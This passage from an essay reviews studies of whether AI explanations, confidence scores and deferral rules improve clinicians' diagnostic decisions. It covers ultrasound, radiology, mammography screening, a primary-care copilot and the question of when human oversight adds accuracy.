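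Individual results also varied widely around the averages. In the ultrasound study, some participants became more accurate with explanations and others less. One agreed with the model on 49 per cent of the images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Those who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would, so a hospital could not have decided in advance whom to give explanations to. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model, whose error was only 9.4 days. They were also working outside their training, since sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus.

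In the insulin study, the improvement over working alone was significant among the four junior doctors but not the four senior ones. After specialists reviewed earlier versions of the explanations, engineers added constraints to stop the explanation program from giving medically implausible reasons, such as citing a rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin. The overlap between the program's top ten reasons and the specialists' own choices rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent. But the constraints did not change the dosing model, so the explanations may have become less faithful to it as they became more plausible. If the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong way, the doctors would no longer be able to see it.

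### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most encouraging recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists wrote down a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, based on a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

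The radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. The second comparison is relevant to premise 5. Its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

The advice also differed between the groups. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, and it was right in 80 per cent of the 20 cases instead of 75 per cent. That is a difference of only one case, but it equals five percentage points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point lead. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better advice from the effect of the explanation format. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group remained ahead. They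 found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. This second test separates the effects better, but it uses fewer cases and leaves out some of those where advice mattered most.

Radiologists appear to have done little checking of GPT-4's advice, judging by how often they followed it. They accepted 30 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning and between 25 and 31 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91 per cent of the time if the reasoning was also correct and 94 per cent if the reasoning was wrong. If they had been checking each step, they should have been more hesitant about a right diagnosis with faulty reasoning.

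GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. The study used a version from February 2024, which was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes, so their advice is more valuable without an explanation, and an explanation has less to add. The mistakes that remain may also be harder for a radiologist to spot.

### What clinicians report and how they perform

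Studies that ask clinicians about explanations are much more positive than studies that test their decisions against a proper comparison. Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies found a benefit on each measure:

| Measure | Studies that measured it | Studies reporting a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 |
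| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for decisions, which looks almost as good as the figure for trust, combines different comparisons. The review lists the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent among the positive results, although 5.2 of those six percentage points came from the predictions alone. When the neurosurgeons changed their minds after seeing a heat map, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.

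The review rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, and 33 of the 51 involved ten clinicians or fewer. In one of the stronger studies, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In an emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions and heat maps for real patients with suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses. Another study tested 27 ophthalmologists on what various AI outputs meant and found that they often understood less than they thought.

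Confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. In the insulin study, doctors rated their confidence at 7.18 out of 10 when working alone, 7.79 with predictions and 8.49 with explanations. Predictions alone significantly raised their confidence but did not significantly improve their doses. In the ultrasound study, confidence also rose slightly with explanations, while trust in the model, if anything, fell. Some participants found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model judged images differently than they did. To find out whether patients benefit, a hospital therefore has to examine its doctors' decisions, not just survey them about whether they like the explanations.

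### The most an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to calculate how much an explanation could improve decisions before anyone tests it on people. They imagine an ideal reader who knows how likely a disease is for every possible combination of findings and always chooses the best action. A program generates an explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so an ideal reader who already has both gains nothing from it:

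*R*(data, prediction, explanation) = *R*(data, prediction)

Here *R* is the average score the ideal reader can achieve. If the reader has all the data the model used, the prediction, like the explanation, is redundant. Explanations can help real people only because they are not ideal readers, and an explanation can raise a person's score by at most the difference between their present score and *R*.

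Suppose a doctor must decide which of 100 patients to biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and leaving a patient alone scores ½. Fifty patients have a suspicious X-ray, and 35 of them have the disease. The other fifty have a clear X-ray, and five of them have the disease. Without the X-rays, the best policy is to do no biopsies, which scores 50. An ideal reader of the X-rays would biopsy only the 50 patients with suspicious ones, scoring 35 + 25 = 60. The information in the X-rays is therefore worth ten points.

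Now suppose a real doctor, helped by predictions without explanations, biopsies 40 of the suspicious patients and finds disease in 28. The doctor also biopsies ten of the patients with clear X-rays and finds disease in one. The 50 remaining patients add 25 points, so the total is 54. An explanation can add at most six points, and only if it corrects all of the doctor's misjudgements. If the doctor had already scored 59, a perfect explanation could add only one point, and an experiment would need a great many patients to detect it.

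The calculation has to include everything the doctor knows. In the sepsis case, the doctor knew about the steroid, which was not among the model's inputs. That knowledge raises the best achievable score, and an explanation that pointed to the white-cell count could help the doctor use it. An ideal reader would not need the explanation, but only because that reader would already know something no real doctor does, which is how often patients with such a record and a recent steroid turn out to have sepsis.

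Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Compared with showing only the model's prediction, highlighting the words that influenced it raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by eight. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most people can already tell whether a reviewer liked a book, and the explanations added almost no useful information to their own judgements.

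### Persuasion and checking

In another condition of the hotel experiment, the program highlighted words at random. This improved people's accuracy by seven points, which was most of the gain that real highlighting produced. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so they probably worked by persuading people to follow the model, which was much better than people at spotting fakes.

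Persuasion alone can look like better judgement. Suppose a model's yes-or-no advice is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person accepts 70 per cent of it, whether it is right or wrong. The person is correct when accepting right advice (56 cases) and when rejecting wrong advice (six cases), for a total of 62. If an explanation raises acceptance to 80 per cent for right and wrong advice alike, the total rises to 68, although the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that is right in only 40 cases, the same increase in acceptance would lower the total from 46 to 44.

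Some studies cannot detect overreliance because they never show participants wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, from 2024, reports a benefit from explained advice, but the study included only cases where the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people follow advice more often improves their accuracy.

Studies that include wrong advice suggest that explanations seldom protect people from it. In one that Ud Din and colleagues review, ten clinicians followed 86 per cent of an AI system's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In another, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. In their study, He and colleagues also gave doctors false explanations for ten cases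 by shuffling the reasons and their effects. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the junior doctors, who had gained most from the genuine explanations.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. An arrow pointing to a hairline fracture does this because the doctor can look and see the break, whereas a list of features that raised a patient's sepsis score doesn't let the doctor check whether the patient has sepsis. Their argument fits many of the disappointing results, but Guo and colleagues object that it is too narrow. A note that a model is unreliable for patients on steroids doesn't help the doctor verify the model's answer, but it could lead the doctor to rely on the examination instead.

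Most of these experiments used post-hoc explanations, which may be false, so they may not count against premise 5, which concerns true reasons. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested true explanations in experiments published in 2021, in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. For some participants, the explanation was the model itself, a simple formula with two features and their weights. These participants became better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not make better use of them. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment.

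Premise 5 therefore fails as a general claim. Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments, but the improvements are usually small, and some reflect people following a good model more often. The premise is most plausible when the explanation points to something the person had overlooked and can check.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If people accept advice too readily, a system could make them commit to an answer before it shows its own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures in 2021, including a delay before the advice appeared. Taken together, the measures reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People liked the most effective versions least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

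In diagnosis, advice can be less useful if doctors must judge the case before seeing it. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial in which lists of possible diagnoses improved family doctors' accuracy with simulated patients if the lists arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia may be less likely to accept any other suggestion, right or wrong. Judging first is therefore most useful when the model makes many errors that the doctor could catch. It may also slow the long-term loss of skill, but short experiments that measure accuracy cannot show that.

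### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called evaluative AI. The doctor would choose which hypotheses to consider, and the system would show the evidence for and against each instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. In the sepsis case, the doctor could ask about infection and about a reaction to the steroid, and see which findings supported each.

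One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a finding is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(finding if true) / *P*(finding if false) ]

Suppose blood pressure falls in 60 per cent of patients with sepsis and 15 per cent of patients without it. A fall in blood pressure then multiplies the odds of sepsis by 4, the ratio of the two percentages. If 30 per cent of patients with sepsis have no fever, compared with 75 per cent of the others, the absence of fever multiplies the odds by 0.4. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, together they multiply the odds by 1.6, which would raise a risk of 10 per cent to 15 per cent. A doctor who sees both figures can decide to disregard the absence of fever because the patient's steroid may have suppressed a fever.

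The evidence for this approach is promising but limited. In a 2024 experiment outside medicine, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations, but under-relied on the system slightly more. The closest clinical tests are small. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which ten clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system when they saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In another, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of heat maps, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent.

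Simply listing several hypotheses may do harm. The radiologists who received GPT-4's five ranked diagnoses accepted its first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where that choice was wrong, more than twice as often as those who received a single diagnosis. The list gave a short justification for each diagnosis but not the evidence against it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can also look complete, so that doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

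### Asking the system questions

A doctor who could question a model might get the one fact they needed, such as what the sepsis risk would be with a normal white-cell count. In 2023, Dylan Slack and colleagues presented TalkToModel, a program that answers such questions in ordinary language by running the underlying model. In their evaluation, 73 per cent of healthcare workers said they would prefer it to a conventional dashboard of explanations. This preference does not show whether they would treat patients better with it.

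In 2025, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju compared the decisions people made with a conversational system and with a dashboard. People who used the conversational system felt they understood the model better and trusted it more, but both groups over-relied on the model. Over-reliance grew when a large language model made the conversation more fluent. Dialogue lets people check an answer, but it can also make the answer more persuasive to people who do not check it.

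### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A model can also report its confidence in each answer. Confidence is calibrated if the model is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent, and likewise at other levels. To be useful for a single patient, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right in 66 per cent of cases and reports 66 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

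Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people decide better when an AI's confidence more reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They asked 110 people to judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. Each of four versions of the AI was correct 66 per cent of the time, and they differed only in how informative their confidence was. Participants' final accuracy was 67 per cent when the confidence was uninformative, and rose to 69, 73 and 78 per cent as it became more informative.

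The 78 per cent is close to the best these participants could have done. On their own, they were right about 53 per cent of the time. If they had accepted every right answer from the AI and relied on themselves for the rest, they would have reached 66 + 0.34 × 53, or 84 per cent, assuming the AI's mistakes were no harder for them than other cases. People also reached 78 per cent with a fifth version of the AI, which was right only 55 per cent of the time but had highly informative confidence. They did better than people who used a more accurate AI with less informative confidence.

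This effect is much larger than most explanations have produced, but the conditions were unusually favourable. In the best versions, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 99 per cent of the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Few medical models have confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones so well, and doctors may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Confidence scores can also mislead in the cases where explanations were supposed to help. A network that has learned to detect a hospital's printed marker may be most confident when the marker is clearest, regardless of the condition of the patient's lungs.

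## When a person and a model together beat either alone

In the experiment with coloured dots, people who saw informative confidence scores were more accurate with the AI than either they or the AI were alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. Premise 6 of the argument for explainable AI, that a person should stay in the loop, depends on complementarity if the person is there to improve accuracy. A hospital whose doctors improve with a model's advice but remain less accurate than the model would make fewer mistakes by letting the model decide. It might still want a doctor for other reasons, such as having someone to answer for the outcome.

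### Who was better to begin with

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Many studies compare the combination only with people alone, which makes the average system look successful.

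The result depended strongly on which of the two was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 below it. One experiment produced both outcomes, using the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI for each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
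| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The weaker partner is also less likely to be the one who is right when the two disagree. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, then in 100 hotel reviews only the AI would be right about 33 times and only the person about 15 times. A person who insisted on their own view in those cases would be wrong about twice as often as right. In the bird task, only the person would be right about 22 times and only the AI about 14.

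Someone who always picked the right answer when either they or the AI had it would score 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The participants fell 19 points short of that on the reviews and five points short on the birds. People therefore had plenty to contribute on the reviews, but the participants could not tell when they were right to disagree with the AI.

In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. In those, the combination beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 on average, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing between fixed options, which is what a diagnosis or a loan decision usually involves.

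In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included groups that received this feedback. On average, combinations with feedback scored 0.12 above the better partner and those without it scored 0.17 below, but the difference could be due to chance. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

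The objection is reasonable, but it offers less hope where the AI is the better partner. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI if they had informative signals to learn from. Following the AI more closely raises a team's accuracy towards the AI's, but not above it. The AI is also the better partner more often now than it was in these experiments. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used fairly simple classifiers that predate today's language models.

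### Counting who corrected whom

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out exact conditions for complementarity in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* by sorting decisions into eight patterns. Each pattern has three digits, which show in order whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Pattern | What happened |
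|---|---|
| 000 | Everything was wrong |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right |
| 010 | The person was wrong and kept their own view |
| 011 | The person was wrong and switched to the AI's right answer |
| 100 | The person was right and switched to the AI's wrong answer |
| 101 | The person was right and kept their own view |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong |
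| 111 | Everything was right |

If each pattern stands for the number of decisions that fit it, then

lead of the final decisions over the AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

lead of the final decisions over the person = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

The remaining patterns cancel out because they add the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Complementarity means that both leads are positive. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, 001 and 110 are zero. The person must then rightly keep their own view more often than they wrongly keep it, and rightly switch more often than they wrongly switch. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the condition on keeping needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

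These conditions are a form of bookkeeping. They explain after an experiment why a team succeeded or failed, but they don't predict which doctors will meet them. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven medical studies, in all of which clinicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Two of the studies came out very differently:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
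| Rightly kept own view (101) | 202 | 954 |
| Wrongly kept own view (010) | 238 | 251 |
| Rightly switched (011) | 46 | 827 |
| Wrongly switched (100) | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong, final decision right (001) | 1 | 245 |
| Both right, final decision wrong (110) | 11 | 173 |
| All decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Accuracy of clinicians alone | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 77.3% | 80.2% |

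In the knee study, radiologists who read scans with advice from a simulated AI made 46 more mistakes than the AI would have made alone. In the endoscopy study, published in 2022, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose growths in video clips. With the tool, they made 775 more correct decisions than the AI would have made alone, and 359 more than they had made in their own first judgements.

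The team failed to beat the AI in four of the seven studies, and in each of those the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts from the knee study do not fit that description, because the radiologists mostly ignored the AI. In the 507 cases where only the radiologist or only the AI was right, the radiologists kept their own view 440 times, including in most of the cases where the AI was right.

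The endoscopists switched more readily, and they were also more selective. They switched in 77 per cent of the cases where only the AI was right and 36 per cent of those where only they were. For the radiologists, the figures were 16 and 9 per cent. How selective a person has to be depends on the AI's lead. Leaving aside the cases where both were right or both wrong, the team beats the AI if

(share of own right views kept) / (share of own wrong views kept) > (cases where only the AI was right) / (cases where only the person was right)

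The radiologists kept 91 per cent of their right views and 84 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08. They needed a ratio of 284/223, or 1.27. The endoscopists kept 64 per cent of their right views and 23 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. They needed only 0.72, because they were more accurate than the AI to start with.

### Advice that repeats what the doctor saw

In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published an experiment that helps explain why experts are so bad at deciding when to defer to a model that disagrees with them. They gave radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays and compared the radiologists' conclusions with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. According to Margondai and colleagues, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction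 as independent of their own reading.

Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia, and the radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by 4. The chance is now 31 per cent. The AI then reports pneumonia, which by itself would multiply the odds by 6. A radiologist who treats this as separate evidence will arrive at 73 per cent. But if the AI responded only to the same shadow, its report adds no information, and the chance is still 31 per cent. A radiologist can also make the opposite mistake and give the AI too little weight. One who has overlooked the shadow should take the report very seriously.

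To weigh the AI's advice properly, a radiologist would need to know how much its evidence overlaps with their own, and few systems show this. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. They also found that radiologists did improve when given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

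A program can also weigh the two judgements. The radiologist records a judgement without seeing the AI's, and the program combines them using a formula fitted to past cases. The radiologist then contributes evidence but no longer makes the decision. Berger and colleagues note that complementarity is well documented when a program combines independent judgements.

### Sending each case to one or the other

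A deferral rule sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the model. Sending a case is worthwhile if

(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a model's confidence is high on 800 of 1,000 cases and low on the other 200. The model is right on 96 per cent of the high-confidence cases and 66 per cent of the low-confidence ones, while a person is right on 85 per cent of each.

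| Correct decisions | Model alone | Person alone | Doubtful cases to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident cases | 768 | 680 | 768 |
| 200 doubtful cases | 132 | 170 | 170 |
| All 1,000 cases | 90.0% | 85.0% | 93.8% |

The person is less accurate than the model overall but still improves the system. Reviewing 200 cases prevents 38 errors, so the arrangement is worthwhile if preventing one error is worth more than the work of about five reviews. If the person also decided the cases where the model is confident, there would be 88 more errors.

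Deferral no longer helps in this example if the doubtful cases are hard for people too, as a blurred X-ray would be. If the person is right on only 60 per cent of them, deferral gives 768 + 120 correct decisions, or 88.8 per cent, which is worse than leaving everything to the model. A hospital could easily miss this, because a person who is right on 60 per cent of the doubtful cases and 91 per cent of the confident ones still has an overall accuracy of 85 per cent. It therefore has to test its doctors on the kind of cases it intends to send them.

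A rule based only on the model's confidence takes no account of the person's strengths. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method called learning to defer, which trains the model and the deferral rule together on cases where people's decisions are also on record. Training tries to minimise

Σ [ (1 − *s*) × (model's error) + *s* × (person's error + *c*) ]

where the sum runs over the training cases, *s* is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the model, and *c* is the cost of a review. The model's errors on the cases it passes on don't count, so it can specialise in the rest. If radiologists are excellent at spotting fractures and poor at spotting early tumours, a model of limited size can concentrate on tumours.

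A specialised model may be worse alone than an ordinary one, so the hospital could not safely run it on a night without a radiologist. Its rule is also fitted to the people whose decisions it was trained on, and may suit their successors badly. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, so practical methods have to use approximations.

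In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google introduced a simpler method, CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), which leaves an existing model unchanged. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to learn at which scores the clinicians were more accurate than the model. If they did better on cases scored between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the system sends them new cases in that range.

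On mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with an arbitrator. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. In tests on tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms for three of five commercial models. These results came from old records, in which clinicians had read the deferred images among many easy ones. Radiologists who see only difficult images, and know it, may read them differently.

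### Two readers for the riskiest mammograms

The largest trial of such a division of labour took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each image for risk. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, one radiologist read images with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every image, so the software never decided by itself that a woman was healthy.

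*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The figures for detection and workload come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

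| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists had 44.2 per cent less reading to do and found more cancers, and women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with a few dozen images, but it leaves some doubt about how much the women benefited. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so extra detections raise it even if interval cancers stay the same. Here screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The next round of screening would probably have found some of the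 extra cancers, and finding those early may help, but others might never have caused harm.

The trial also cannot establish complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial described in the review, does allow that comparison. One radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both results were close enough to count as no worse than two radiologists. The radiologist therefore seems to have improved on the AI alone, but not by much.

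Dividing the work by risk score also requires a given score to mean the same thing everywhere. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores differed from those in the earlier test data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold needed recalibration. Without that correction, a rule meant to send 200 of every 1,000 images to a second reader might send 50 or 500.

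### A copilot during the consultation

Mammography suits a division of labour because images arrive in large numbers and software can sort them before anyone looks. A family doctor has to work with the AI while the patient is talking. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this arrangement with 13 family doctors in Madrid. In April and May 2025, the doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a program using clinical guidelines and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

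The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their lists included the correct diagnosis in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the copilot and 62.3 per cent without it. Their first choice was correct in 57.0 per cent with the copilot and 47.8 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors without the copilot were not allowed to look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice would probably be smaller.

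When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations. That looks like severe over-reliance. But the copilot also ran unseen in the other consultations, and doctors often made the same mistake there without its help:

| Copilot's leading suggestion | Doctors agreed when they saw it | Doctors agreed without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
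| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Seeing the copilot's suggestion raised the doctors' agreement with it by about 17 percentage points, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Their first choices improved because the copilot was right more often than wrong, and there is no sign that they filtered out its wrong suggestions. The 40 per cent in the last column shows that the doctors and the AI tended to make the same mistakes on the same cases, so each had fewer of the other's errors to correct.

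Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the copilot working alone, and say their results do not establish synergy. The benefit seemed concentrated in the harder half of the cases. The copilot raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter and by 31 in the next hardest, made no clear difference in the second easiest, and lowered accuracy by eight points in the easiest. Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because the researchers classed a case as hard if the doctors without the copilot had got it wrong. If those doctors were just unlucky, the copilot would still appear to help.

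### What a large gap leaves to correct

Systems newer than GPT-4o are much further ahead of unaided doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October, of its system MAI-DxO. The system works through a simulated case as a doctor would, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

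The physicians were generalists. Park (2026), in *“Better than a doctor”: Microsoft unveils diagnostic tool MAI-DxO*, a South Korean news report, relays the objection that a real hospital would give such hard cases to specialists or a team. This objection weakens any claim that the system beats the best medical care. It matters less for hospitals without such specialists, and it does not explain the lead on emergency cases.

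Suppose a physician from the study reviews the system's diagnoses of 100 very hard cases, and the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system is wrong in 17 cases, and the physician knows the right answer in 36 per cent of those, or about six. In about 53 other cases, the system is right and the physician's own diagnosis is wrong. A physician who corrects all six errors but also overrules seven of the 53 correct diagnoses makes the results worse. To improve on the system, the physician must be more than 8.7 times as likely to keep a right diagnosis as a wrong one when the system disagrees. On the emergency cases, the ratio must be above 4.5. The endoscopists, the more successful of the two groups of clinicians above, managed 2.7.

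The true position could be worse than this, because the cases that defeat the system may also be the hardest for the physician. It could also be better, because a physician who reads the system's reasoning might recognise a right answer they would never have thought of. Experience with earlier models is not encouraging, though. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent, only slightly above the 74 per cent for those without it and far below the 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

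Simulated cases put the physician at one disadvantage, because everything relevant is in the case file and the system can ask for any of it. In the sepsis case, the doctor knew about a steroid that the program had no means of discovering. With such knowledge, a doctor can improve on the system's decisions without being the better diagnostician in general. Suppose the same physician overrules the system in only five of the 100 cases, each time because of a fact the system did not have, and is right in four of them. Accuracy rises from 83 to 86 per cent, even though the physician alone would have got only 36 per cent right.

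As a claim about accuracy, premise 6 therefore holds only under fairly narrow conditions. The person must be better than the model on an identifiable group of cases, or have relevant information that the model lacks, and must accept the model's other decisions. When the two are about equally good, as in the endoscopy study, ordinary advice can be enough. The more the model outperforms the doctor, the more the hospital needs a rule for selecting cases to review, because a doctor who reviews everything and trusts their own judgement will do more harm than good.

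Software might help the doctor find the missing facts. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a small language model to read a radiology report and pick out findings that an image model's risk score had not already taken into account. During training, it earned a reward according to

(best achievable result with the findings and the score) − (best achievable result with the score alone)

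The method assigns no value to a finding that the score already reflects, however important it is medically. An ordinary explanation, by contrast, lists what the model did use. In a controlled study of online content moderation, findings that added to the score improved people's decisions. For the medical task, the researchers interviewed one cardiologist and one internist, so it is still unknown whether this kind of help would make doctors better at judging when to overrule a model. The method also works only on recorded information, so it could show the doctor a steroid listed on the drug chart, but not that a patient looks well.

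## What a human overseer needs in order to make a difference

If a doctor's review doesn't make an AI system more accurate, a hospital may still want a doctor involved to keep control of the system and answer for what it does. Premise 6 of the argument for explainable AI, that a person should stay in the loop, is then a claim about human oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene in its decisions or reverse them. Whether this makes patients safer depends on what the overseer is meant to prevent and whether the hospital has given them a realistic chance of preventing it.

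### Which reasons call for a person on every case

Rare failures are the best argument for having a person review every case. Software that reads chest X-rays better than most radiologists might still miss, once in several thousand images, a collapsed lung that a student would see. Only someone who looks at that image before the patient goes home can prevent the harm. This argument holds only if the reviewer recognises the failure and does not do more harm by overruling the software when it is right.

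An appeal is enough for some errors, and it costs far less. A patient whose prescription the software wrongly refuses to renew will notice and can ask for a doctor. But a patient who wrongly gets a renewal has no reason to complain, and a woman whose cancer the software missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Reviewers' time is therefore best spent on errors that patients cannot notice, or that do serious harm before an appeal could succeed.

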